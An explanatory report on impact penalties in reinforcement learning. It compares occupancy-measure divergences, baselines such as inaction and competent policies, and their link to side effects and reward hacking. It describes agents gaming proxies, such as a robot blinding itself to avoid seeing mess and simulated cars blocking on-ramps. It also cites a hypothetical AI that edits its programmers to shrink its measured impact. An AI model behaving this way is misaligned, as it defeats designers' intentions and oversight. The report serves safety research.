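# Impact penalties based on state occupancy: keeping an agent close to the states a baseline policy would visit

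## What does it mean to penalise a change in the states an agent visits?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A designer can subtract an impact penalty from that reward to discourage the agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Some impact penalties are based on states, the situations the agent can find itself in or bring about. These penalties grow as the agent's state, or the distribution of states it visits over time, moves away from what a reference behaviour would have produced.

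*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples that show why it is hard to decide which changes to penalise. In the first, an agent has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The agent will break the vase if it walks straight ahead, and going round takes slightly longer. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette. Both the vase and the eggs would be broken irreversibly, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the task. The designer wants the agent to spare the vase and break the eggs, preferably without having to write a separate rule for each.

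The broken vase is a side effect. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can always add a negative reward for breaking it. But they worry about the many other possible side effects. A robot that moves boxes might also short out a socket or damage the walls. If its reward depends only on the box, the robot is indifferent to everything else in the room and may do a great deal of damage for a tiny advantage.

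Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the reward a designer would ideally write into a task part and an environment part. The task part is fairly easy to specify, since the designer built the agent for that task. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong. Penalising large changes is a rough substitute for the environment part, and it assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. That assumption fails when, for example, a house is on fire, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's impact can be neutral or even good. They focus on side effects that would remain if the agent optimised its reward perfectly, and exclude accidents that happen while it is still learning.

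### States, policies and occupancy

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state once the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward R(s,a). The next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The return of a policy is its expected discounted reward,

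J(π,R) = (1−γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ)],

where E averages over the chance in both the policy and the environment. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor in front turns the sum into a weighted average, on the same scale as a single reward.

If a counter takes the place of the reward in this formula, the result is the state-action occupancy measure, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, write as

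μ(s,a) = (1−γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ=s, aₜ=a}].

1{…} equals one when the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and zero otherwise. The values of μ over all state-action pairs add up to one, so μ is a probability distribution. It gives the discounted share of time the agent spends in each pair. Summing μ(s, a) over the actions gives the state occupancy μ(s).

Suppose the state records only whether the vase is whole or broken. Let γ be 0.9, and let the vase be whole at steps 0 and 1 and broken from step 2 onwards. The occupancy of "whole" is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, and that of "broken" is the remaining 0.81. If the vase had stayed whole for the first twenty steps instead, the occupancy of "broken" would be only 0.12. Discounting gives late damage less weight, even though the vase ends up broken in both cases.

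Return is the average reward under the occupancy measure. At each step the reward R(sₜ,aₜ) equals the sum of 1{sₜ=s, aₜ=a} R(s,a) over all pairs, because the counter is zero for every pair but the actual one. Putting that sum into the formula for J and moving it outside the expectation gives

J(π,R) = Σ μ(s,a) R(s,a).

With a reward of 1 for each step at which the vase is whole, the first agent earns 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19 by the original formula and 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.19 by the new one. The new formula uses only the occupancy and the reward, so a policy affects the return only through its occupancy. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same under every reward function, including the one the designer had in mind but failed to write down. Much of the interest in occupancy penalties comes from this fact.

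### The penalised objective

For penalties on single states, Lindner and colleagues give a form that covers most proposals. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's reward at step t becomes

R_task(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ),

where bₜ is a baseline state, d is a deviation measure and λ is the penalty weight. The designer has to choose all three.

A natural baseline is the agent's starting state, but this gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that other people would have made, a fault known as interference. An alternative is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as taking a "noop" action, which they assume has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The deviation measure then has to turn the difference between two states into a number. A crude measure checks only whether the agent could still get back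 to the baseline. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, measures how many other states the agent has made unreachable.

The penalty's weight can make an agent spare the vase but still break eggs for an omelette. Suppose, for illustration, that the detour round the vase reduces reward by 1, the omelette adds 50, and any breakage incurs a single penalty of λ. Any λ between 1 and 50 then makes the agent take the detour and cook the omelette. If the detour reduces reward by 60, no weight works, since any λ large enough to save the vase also prevents the omelette. Only a deviation measure that penalises breaking the vase more than breaking the eggs could help. A strict constraint would be worse still because, as Krakovna and colleagues note, an agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can never make an omelette, whatever the reward.

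An occupancy penalty follows the same pattern one level up. The designer compares whole distributions, and subtracts the penalty from the return of the policy instead of from the reward at each step:

maximise J(π,R) − λ · D(μ, ν),

where μ is the agent's occupancy measure and ν that of a baseline policy. The baseline policy need not be inaction. It is often a policy that already does the job tolerably well, such as a model of a human driver.

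### Three ways to measure the difference

The function D is usually one of three standard quantities. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, define them, for distributions over a countable set of states, as follows:

- Total variation: TV(μ,ν) = ½ Σ |μ(s) − ν(s)|
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(s) ln(μ(s)/ν(s))
- Chi-squared divergence: χ²(μ‖ν) = Σ (μ(s) − ν(s))² / ν(s)

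Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of states. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the baseline's over the states the agent visits. Chi-squared divergence squares the difference between the two probabilities for each state, divides it by the baseline's probability, and sums the results, so a difference of a given size counts more in states the baseline rarely visits.

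Let the agent's occupancy be 0.5 for "whole" and 0.5 for "broken", and the baseline's 0.9 and 0.1. (With γ = 0.9 and a vase that starts whole, these are the figures for an agent that breaks it with probability 1/9 at each step and a baseline that does so with probability 1/81.) Then:

- TV = ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4
- KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51
- χ² = 0.16/0.9 + 0.16/0.1 = 0.18 + 1.60 = 1.78

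Nearly all of the chi-squared figure comes from the broken vase. The contrast sharpens if the agent stays as it is while the baseline becomes more careful:

| Baseline's occupancy (whole / broken) | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.61 | 24.25 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.499 | 2.76 | 249.25 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.50 | infinite | infinite |

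Each tenfold drop in the baseline's share of "broken" adds a little over 1 to the KL divergence and multiplies chi-squared by roughly ten. Total variation hardly changes, and under this definition it cannot exceed 1.

The last row depends on the support of the baseline's distribution, which is the set of states to which it gives a probability above zero. If the agent visits a state outside that support, the formulas for KL and chi-squared divide by zero, and the result is treated as infinite by convention. No finite reward can then make up for the penalty, however small λ is, so the penalty effectively forbids visiting such states. A baseline that does nothing never breaks an egg, so with that baseline either divergence rules out making an omelette. Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared guarantee requires the agent to stay within the baseline's support.

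An agent is penalised less for leaving out states that the baseline visits. Compared with the baseline of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that never breaks the vase has a KL divergence of 0.105 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.111. Neither divergence is symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. Gibbs and Su warn that authors differ over the order for chi-squared, and that some leave out the ½ in total variation. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) leave it out, so by their definition the pair worked out above would be 0.8 apart.

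### From side effects to reward hacking

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues outlined most of the field in a few paragraphs. They considered penalising distance from the initial state, but noted that the agent would then resist changes from every other source. They then suggested comparing the future state "(or distribution over future states)" under the agent's policy with the one under a passive policy. But passivity is hard to define, since an agent that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box isn't being passive. They therefore proposed starting instead from a policy known to be safe, even if it is far from the best, and letting the agent improve on it.

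*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017; manuscript dated 2015) considers a much more powerful machine. Its baseline is the world in which nobody succeeded in turning the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal along a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. They describe the world by a vast list of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is the largest difference, over all settings of those variables, between a setting's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. This penalty compares distributions and is closely related to total variation, but the distributions express uncertainty about which world will come about, whereas an occupancy measure describes how a policy divides its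 time among states.

The proposal remained abstract, but in 2018 Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, a deviation measure that a program could compute, at least in a small world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli soon generalised it to attainable utility, which considers how well the agent could still do at a range of other goals rather than which states it can still reach.

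Occupancy measures already had other uses by then, including imitation learning and exploration. *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization* (2020), for example, uses a divergence penalty to keep training stable rather than to limit side effects. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2023) were the first to propose an occupancy penalty for the kind of safety discussed here, in the workshop paper *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*. They kept that title for a longer version in 2024, then switched to chi-squared divergence in *Correlated Proxies* (2025), the version published at a major machine-learning conference.

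They were arguing against a different remedy, the action-distribution penalty, which compares the actions two policies choose in each state. Their example is a car on a coastal road beside a cliff. A slightly higher probability of turning sharply towards the edge barely changes the distribution of actions but greatly changes the distribution of states, because the car may drive off the cliff and stay at the bottom.

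Laidlaw and colleagues targeted reward hacking, which differs from a side effect. Amodei and colleagues explain both with a cleaning robot. If the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, it has caused a side effect. The office is clean, but the robot has damaged something that the reward left out. If the robot switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess, it has hacked its reward, and the office is still dirty. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing a proxy reward, on which the designer trains the agent, with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline policy does. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed. The trained cars block the on-ramps so that the motorway flows freely, while the drivers on the ramps wait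 indefinitely.

By that definition, side effects and reward hacking overlap but are not the same. Suppose that delivering a box is worth 10 and a vase is worth 3. A robot that delivers the box and breaks the vase has caused a side effect, but it has not hacked its reward, because its true reward of 7 is better than the 0 of a baseline that stands still. If the vase is worth 15, the true reward is -5 and the same behaviour is both a side effect and reward hacking. Writers also use the terms loosely. Lindner and colleagues count an agent that exploits a flaw in a video game as an example of side effects, which most writers would now call reward hacking.

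Research on both problems continues. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites the reachability work in discussing agents that call software tools. On reward hacking, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops new training algorithms that still depend on accurate estimates of occupancy, and *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports many gridworld cases in which no weight on an occupancy penalty ranks policies correctly. The two literatures have had little contact. Laidlaw and colleagues' 2024 paper cites Turner's impact penalties in a list of alternative ways to avoid reward hacking, alongside methods that only optimise less hard.

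## How do penalties on single states relate to penalties on whole distributions?

Some penalties on single states depend on the policy only through its occupancy measure, so they can also be written as functions of that distribution. The derivations below for the two inaction baselines combine the definitions in Krakovna and colleagues with the occupancy formula for return. These derivations and the calculations with vases are new to this report.

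### When a state penalty is an ordinary reward

Take the stepwise inaction baseline first. An agent in state s takes action a and reaches s′, whereas doing nothing in s would have led to b′. The penalty for that step is d(s′,b′). Chance may affect both s′ and b′, but s and a settle the probability of every pair of outcomes, so the expected penalty is a fixed number:

c(s,a) = E[d(s′,b′) | s,a].

The policy has no influence on c. Averaging c over a run works just as it did for reward, so the expected discounted total is Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a), and the penalised objective becomes

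Σ μ(s,a) [R(s,a) − λ c(s,a)].

This is the return of an ordinary reward, R − λc. The penalty is linear in the occupancy measure, so if one occupancy is an even mixture of two others, its penalty is the average of theirs. Suppose d is 1 when the agent's vase is broken and the baseline's is whole, and 0 otherwise. Then c is 1 for breaking a whole vase and 0 for everything else. If the deviation measure covers the whole room, the same formula also gives a penalty for every other object.

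To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues also simulate what would follow from s′ and b′ if the agent stayed inactive. The simulation starts from the same two states, so c still depends only on s and a, provided the deviation measure is fixed. If the agent learns its reachability estimates during training, c keeps changing until those estimates settle.

The inaction baseline, in which the agent has done nothing since the start, brings in the clock. Suppose the agent lifts a vase off a conveyor belt just before step 0, and the vase would otherwise have fallen and broken at step 10. A whole vase matches the baseline at step 9 and differs from it at step 10, although nothing in the agent's own world has changed. The expected penalty for being in state s is therefore a different number cₜ(s) at each step, and the total is

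Σₜ Σₛ μₜ(s) cₜ(s), where μₜ(s) = (1−γ) γᵗ P(sₜ=s).

Here μₜ(s) is the part of the state occupancy that comes from step t, and μ(s) is the sum of these parts over all steps. The penalty is linear in the parts, but μ(s) alone does not generally determine it. A designer can turn the penalty back into an ordinary reward by including the step number in the state, but this requires a separate copy of every state for each step.

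If a chance event such as a gust of wind could break the vase in either world, the designer may want to compare the two worlds under the same weather. The penalty then depends on which baseline state is paired with which actual state, so the enlarged state has to record the baseline state too. The stepwise baseline doesn't need this record, because its two worlds share their whole history up to the last action.

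### Why a divergence is different

The earlier uses of occupancy measures also relied on divergences. In imitation learning, Ho and Ermon's GAIL (2016) trains an agent to match a demonstrator's occupancy measure, as Laidlaw and colleagues recount. In exploration, Lee and colleagues' *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) trains an agent to bring its distribution over states close to a chosen target.

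Unlike the state penalties above, these objectives are not linear in occupancy. Return to the baseline that spends 0.9 of its discounted time with the vase whole and 0.1 with it broken. If the agent's share of "broken" is x, the chi-squared divergence is (x − 0.1)²/0.9 + (x − 0.1)²/0.1, or about 11.1 (x − 0.1)². Now suppose the vase blocks a corridor, so that the agent earns 1 for every step at which it is broken and 0 otherwise. With a penalty weight of 0.1125, the agent maximises

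x − 1.25 (x − 0.1)².

With γ = 0.9 and a vase that starts whole, three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Share of time broken | Return | Weighted penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never break the vase | 0 | 0 | 0.0125 | −0.0125 |
| Break it with probability 1/9 at each step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Break it at once | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The middle policy is the best possible, since the total peaks at x = 0.5. No ordinary reward on these states and actions makes it the only best policy. Under such a reward the total is linear in occupancy, so the middle policy's total is a weighted average of the other two, and it can tie with them but cannot beat both. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove more generally that every ordinary reward has a best policy that never randomises, whereas some convex functions of occupancy have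 none. (A function is convex if its value at a mixture never exceeds the mixture of its values. All three measures of difference defined earlier are convex.) *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) makes the same point about inferring goals from behaviour, where an equivalent fixed reward may not exist.

A strict limit on occupancy can also force a policy to randomise. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example in which one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, but a safety rule allows the first at most three-quarters of the time. The best policy takes the first action with probability 3/4.

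The penalty for being in a state also depends on how often the agent visits it. Laidlaw and colleagues write chi-squared divergence as the average of μ(s,a)/ν(s,a) − 1 over the agent's own visits, and the same formula works for states alone. A step with a broken vase then adds nothing if the agent's share of such steps equals the baseline's 0.1, but it adds 4 if the share is 0.5 and 8 if it is 0.9. A stepwise inaction penalty for breaking a vase is the same however often the agent does it.

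Even so, such problems are not necessarily hard to solve. The occupancy measures that policies can produce are described by linear equations, which require the time spent in each state to equal the share that starts there plus the discounted flow from other states. Minimising a convex function over the set of these measures is a standard problem, even though the same objective may not be convex in the policy's action probabilities. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this hidden convexity.

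Zahavy and colleagues solve the problem using ordinary reinforcement learning, changing the reward in each round. They take the slope of the objective at the average occupancy so far, train a policy with that slope as a fixed reward, add the new policy's occupancy to the average, and repeat. In the vase example, the slope is 1 − 2.5 (x − 0.1), so the reward favours breaking the vase at once while the average x is below 0.5 and leaving it alone when the average is above 0.5. The trained policies alternate between these two, and the average settles at 0.5.

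### What an occupancy measure leaves out

An agent can reproduce that average by choosing between the two policies at the start of each run. It breaks the vase at step 0 with probability 5/9, and otherwise never touches it. We call this the one-off policy, and we call the policy that breaks the vase with probability 1/9 at every step the gradual policy. The one-off policy is history-dependent, because it treats a whole vase differently at step 0 and at step 1, while the gradual policy is memoryless, because its choice depends only on the current state.

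Both policies have a share of 0.5 for "broken" and the same state-action occupancies. The pair "whole, break", for example, has an occupancy of 0.5 × 1/9 = 0.056 under the gradual policy and 0.1 × 5/9 = 0.056 under the one-off policy. Any divergence from any baseline therefore gives both policies the same penalty. Yet after twenty steps the vase is still whole in 44% of runs under the one-off policy and in only 9% under the gradual policy, which is certain to break it eventually. The penalties are equal because the gradual policy often breaks the vase late, when discounting gives the damage little weight.

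Such pairs are easy to construct. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that every history-dependent policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same state-action occupancy. In each state, the counterpart chooses each action with probability μ(s,a)/μ(s). For the one-off policy, this is 0.056/0.5 = 1/9 when the vase is whole, which gives the gradual policy. The result holds for any discount factor below 1, provided the agent clears its memory at the start of every run. Without discounting, it can fail if the occupancy is infinite. The counterpart also depends on the discount factor, so the same two policies no longer match at γ = 0.99, where the share of "whole" is 0.45 under the one-off policy but 0.08 under the gradual one.

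Two different memoryless policies can form such a pair only if they differ solely in states they never visit. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, show that memoryless policies with the same occupancy over transitions produce the same distribution of runs. A penalty on state occupancy alone discards more information. For example, a care robot might have two patients and a state that records which one it is visiting today. One policy tosses a coin every morning to choose a patient. Another always stays with the patient it started with, who was chosen at random. Both are memoryless and give each patient half the robot's time on average, but under the second policy one patient never gets a visit. A state penalty cannot distinguish the two policies, but a state-action penalty can, because only the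 first policy ever switches patients.

These differences matter to a designer who cares about what happens within each run, such as whether a particular vase survives, whether a warning came before the dangerous step, or whether the same patient always goes without a visit. They matter less to someone who runs thousands of robots and pays for the average damage. One remedy is to add the missing information to the state, for instance by recording which patients have already had a visit.

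A penalty that uses the inaction baseline can distinguish the two vase policies because the baseline depends on the time step. In the example where the vase would have fallen off the conveyor belt at step 10, the agent could receive a penalty of 1 for each step at which the vase is broken under either its own policy or the baseline, but not both. The discounted total is then 0.26 for the gradual policy and 0.46 for the one-off policy, although their ordinary occupancies are identical.

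The designer can also compute a divergence for each run separately and average the results. This average equals the divergence of the average occupancy if the penalty is linear, and is at least as large if the penalty is convex. For strongly convex functions, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) show in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that the gap grows with the variation between runs. Both vase policies have a chi-squared divergence of 1.78 from the baseline on average occupancy. Computed run by run, the average divergence is 2.57 for the gradual policy and 4.00 for the one-off policy, whose runs are all at one extreme or the other. The run-by-run version therefore penalises the one-off policy more, even though that policy saves more vases, so it is not necessarily safer for a designer who wants vases to survive.

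Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, argue that when a policy gets only one chance, as with a trading strategy, a self-driving car or a patient's treatment, it should be judged on single runs. In one test, an agent had twelve steps to match an expert that spent one-third of its time in one state and two-thirds in another. A history-dependent policy matched these proportions in every run, while the best policy for average occupancy sometimes did not. Mutti and colleagues thought the difference would fade over infinitely long runs, but Santos and colleagues proved that it can persist when the occupancy is discounted.

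Planning is harder when the agent is judged on single runs. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves that history-dependent policies can then do strictly better than any memoryless one. Adding the occupancy built up so far to the state makes the problem an ordinary decision process again, much as adding the time step does for the inaction baseline.

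### Penalising actions as a special case

An action-distribution penalty is also a function of occupancy. For a memoryless policy, the ratio μ(s,a)/μ(s) gives the probability of each action in every state the policy visits, so the occupancy determines the average over visits of any penalty on those probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the penalty is convex in the action probabilities, this average is convex in the occupancy. Their result covers finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards and memoryless policies. It requires state-action occupancy, because state occupancy alone may not determine which action the agent chose.

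For KL divergence, a standard identity shows exactly what the action penalty leaves out. Write π for the agent's policy and π₀ for the baseline policy. Then

KL over state-action pairs = KL over states + Σ μ(s) KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s)).

The last term is the usual action-distribution penalty. The gradual policy breaks a whole vase with probability 1/9 per step, compared with 1/81 for the baseline. The action term is 0.075 and the state term is 0.51, so a designer who penalises only actions leaves out most of the difference. The restriction to memoryless policies also matters here, because the one-off policy has the same occupancy but an action penalty of 0.18.

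When the discount factor is 0, only the first step counts. Both policies then face the same distribution of starting states, so the state term vanishes and the two kinds of penalty coincide. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this case includes the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences, which treats each reply as a single action with no later consequences.

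## What should the agent be compared with?

To measure an agent's impact, a designer must compare the world it acts in with some other world. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call this choice the baseline problem and find that the intuitive options all have shortcomings. The main candidates are the agent's starting state, the world in which nobody switched it on, a policy of doing nothing, and a policy that already does the job competently. They differ in what the designer must know to compute them and in which behavior the resulting penalty wrongly permits or punishes.

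### The starting state

The starting state is the easiest baseline to compute, since the designer only has to record how things stood when the agent began. It works well if the agent is the only source of change. If people or natural processes also change things, the penalty covers their changes too, and the agent can reduce the penalty by preventing those changes.

In their paper on stepwise relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this interference in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares. It represents a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action the agent takes. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry human eats it. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square. It can go left and then down, which leaves the sushi alone, or step into the sushi's square, which pushes the dish off the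 belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, so even a tiny penalty can determine which one the agent chooses. With the starting state as the baseline, penalties on relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to push the sushi off the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues do not use occupancy measures, but the same conflict appears with them. Suppose the state records only whether the sushi is on the belt or eaten, and the human eats it after one step unless the agent interferes. With γ = 0.9, if the agent leaves the sushi alone, the sushi is on the belt for 0.1 of the discounted time and eaten for 0.9. If the agent holds the dish in place, the sushi is on the belt the whole time, as it is in a baseline fixed at the starting state.

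| What the agent does | Total variation from starting state | Total variation from doing nothing | Chi-squared from starting state | Chi-squared from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sushi alone | 0.9 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| Holds it in place | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |

Changing the baseline swaps the two total variation distances. With chi-squared divergence and the starting state as the baseline, no task reward could make up for letting the human eat, because the sushi is never eaten in the baseline. Under total variation, a longer belt weakens the incentive to stop the human from eating but does not remove it. If the sushi took ten steps to reach the human, leaving it alone would still give a total variation of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

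In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) formally define an interference incentive: a penalty creates one if, with the task reward removed, some policy scores better than the baseline policy. An agent without a task has no good reason to depart from what would happen by default. Their version of the penalty is a bonus for still being able to complete other tasks later. On its own, this bonus would encourage the agent to take food away from a human, because food that has been eaten can't be used for any later task. They therefore use the baseline as a filter, so that the agent loses nothing on tasks that would have become impossible anyway. They prove that the filtered bonus creates no interference incentive in a deterministic environment.

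By the same definition, an occupancy penalty creates no interference incentive even when the world is random, provided ν is the baseline policy's own occupancy, because the baseline policy then has a divergence of zero, the lowest possible. A penalty that compares single states can create such an incentive. Suppose the wind breaks a vase with probability 0.9, independently in the real world and in the baseline world, and the agent incurs a penalty of 1 if the vase is broken in only one of them. Doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Smashing the vase has an expected penalty of only 0.1, because the baseline vase will probably break too. The total variation distance between the two distributions of outcomes is 0 for doing nothing and 0.1 for smashing the vase, so a penalty based on it correctly favors doing nothing.

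### The world without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. This baseline also removes the reason to take the sushi, since the human would have eaten it in that world too. To compute this baseline, the AI needs a probability distribution over how the world would develop without it, including how people would respond. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that if the start signal failed, the designers would probably try again, so the baseline world might soon contain the AI. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running, because otherwise the news that it was on would count as part of its impact.

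This baseline permits an agent to do anything that a stand-in would have done instead. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes two AIs that share a task, either of which would do all of it if the other failed. Each can reason that almost the same things would have happened without it, so each has almost no impact by its own measure, however much the two change together.

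In a simulator, it is easy to run the world without the agent. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how the test suite SafeLife does this to score side effects. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. After the agent finishes, the program runs the board for another 1,000 steps. It also runs a fresh copy, without the agent, to the same point in time. For each board, it calculates the share of the steps in which each square holds a given type of cell, then measures how much rearranging would turn one pattern of shares into the other. In one example, an agent that destroys a structure containing four of the seven living cells scores 4/7. These shares are undiscounted occupancies, computed separately for each square, though the paper does not use that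 term.

A simpler version of the same idea compares the agent with a policy of doing nothing, where the agent is present but always takes the noop action. The two versions can differ because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there, as a robot does when it stands in a doorway and blocks it. The designer needs a noop action and a way to predict what would follow from it. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment for this in their gridworld experiments. The designer also has to decide whether the inaction began at the start or only at the last step, a choice that mainly affects offsetting.

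With either version, the agent may still have an incentive to control other people once it has a task, because people react to what it does. Arbital gives the example of an AI that edits its programmers to behave as they would have if it had done nothing, because their natural reactions would have counted as its impact. This doesn't contradict Krakovna and colleagues' proof, which concerns an agent without a task.

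### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually harmless for a cleaning robot, but a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. In the paper that contains the sushi gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving the car would therefore not be penalised for spilling coffee in it under the stepwise inaction baseline, because the alternative at every moment is a crash. The baseline of inaction since the start can be just as bad, for example when an agent takes over from a human driver while the car is already moving (Lindner and colleagues).

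Suppose a car without a driver leaves the road at step 2. With γ = 0.9, the inaction baseline spends 0.19 of its discounted time on the road and 0.81 crashed. A careful driver who never leaves the road is then 0.81 away from the baseline in total variation, while an agent that lets the car crash is at distance 0, so a divergence between occupancies penalizes safe driving. With the same baseline, a deviation measure that counts only lost options has the opposite fault of being too lenient, because a wrecked car has few options left to lose.

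This matters most in continuous control, where the agent has to keep correcting a process that is already in motion, as in driving, flying or balancing. A noop in a gridworld often leaves everything where it was, but continuous control may have no neutral action. For example, if a robot arm is holding a heavy load and its motors cut out, the load falls. Lindner and colleagues consider safe baselines for such tasks an open problem that must be solved before impact penalties can be used there. Krakovna's talk slides, *Measuring side effects*, list the winding road as an open question, along with how to define inaction outside toy environments.

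Researchers also disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy, while Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, want it to be whatever happens by default, safe or not. They argue that a bad outcome that would have happened by default is not a side effect, because the agent did not cause it. That is convincing for the sushi, which has nothing to do with the agent's task. It is less convincing for the car, because the agent is in charge of the steering and a crash would be its fault. An occupancy penalty also pulls the agent towards the baseline, so the baseline has to be reasonably safe whoever is to blame.

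### A competent policy

For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggested a baseline that follows the road, but acknowledged that such a policy is hard to define without referring to the task. Experts can sometimes write one by hand, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Designers can also learn the baseline from records of what people do, as some researchers have done in control simulators. They then need enough records, or a good enough simulator, to estimate which states the policy visits.

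An agent held close to such a policy also keeps its faults. If human drivers speed for a tenth of the time, the agent can do the same without penalty, while a safer manoeuvre that no human has tried counts as a deviation. Past practice can be surprisingly poor. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analysed data on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. They count a treatment as harmful to a patient who does worse on it than he or she would have done on a reference treatment. For each treatment decision, they subtract the probability of harm, multiplied by a weight, from the outcome. The results below are for a weight of 3, with one fixed drug combination as the reference:

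| Policy | Outcome (higher is better) | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments in the records | 3.35 | 0.38 |
| Treatments chosen at random | 3.36 | 0.34 |
| Trained on outcome alone | 6.06 | 0.27 |
| Trained with the harm penalty | 5.32 | 0.12 |

The recorded policy did worse than random choice on both measures. A strong penalty for departing from it would have kept the agent near the worst policy in the table. Li and colleagues also describe a version that compares the agent with a reference policy, which would carry the same risk if a designer took that policy from the records.

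Their definition of harm also depends on how a patient's outcomes on the two treatments are related, which no data can show because nobody can observe the same patient on both. Li and colleagues assume a correlation ρ between the two outcomes and recommend trying a range of values. Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome by 1, and outcomes on either treatment follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Their formula then gives a harm rate of Φ(−1/√(2 − 2ρ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 24% for ρ = 0 and 16% for ρ = 0.5, and it falls to zero as ρ approaches 1. An occupancy penalty compares only the two overall distributions, so it doesn't need ρ, but it also cannot show whether a particular patient is worse off.

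Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, judge how badly an agent has done by comparing it with a reference value instead of a reference policy. This baseline value, V₀, is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. An agent that earns less than V₀ has made things worse. They criticise Laidlaw and colleagues' use of a freely chosen baseline policy, because that policy may be so good that an agent can fall short of it without doing harm. They also reject random actions as a standard, because these barely matter in some environments and may be disastrous in others.

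A robot that knocks over a vase also earns less than V₀, so Marklund and colleagues need a second value to mark a catastrophe. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. (Formally, it is independent of the true reward and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest program can describe.) Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

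V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V₀.

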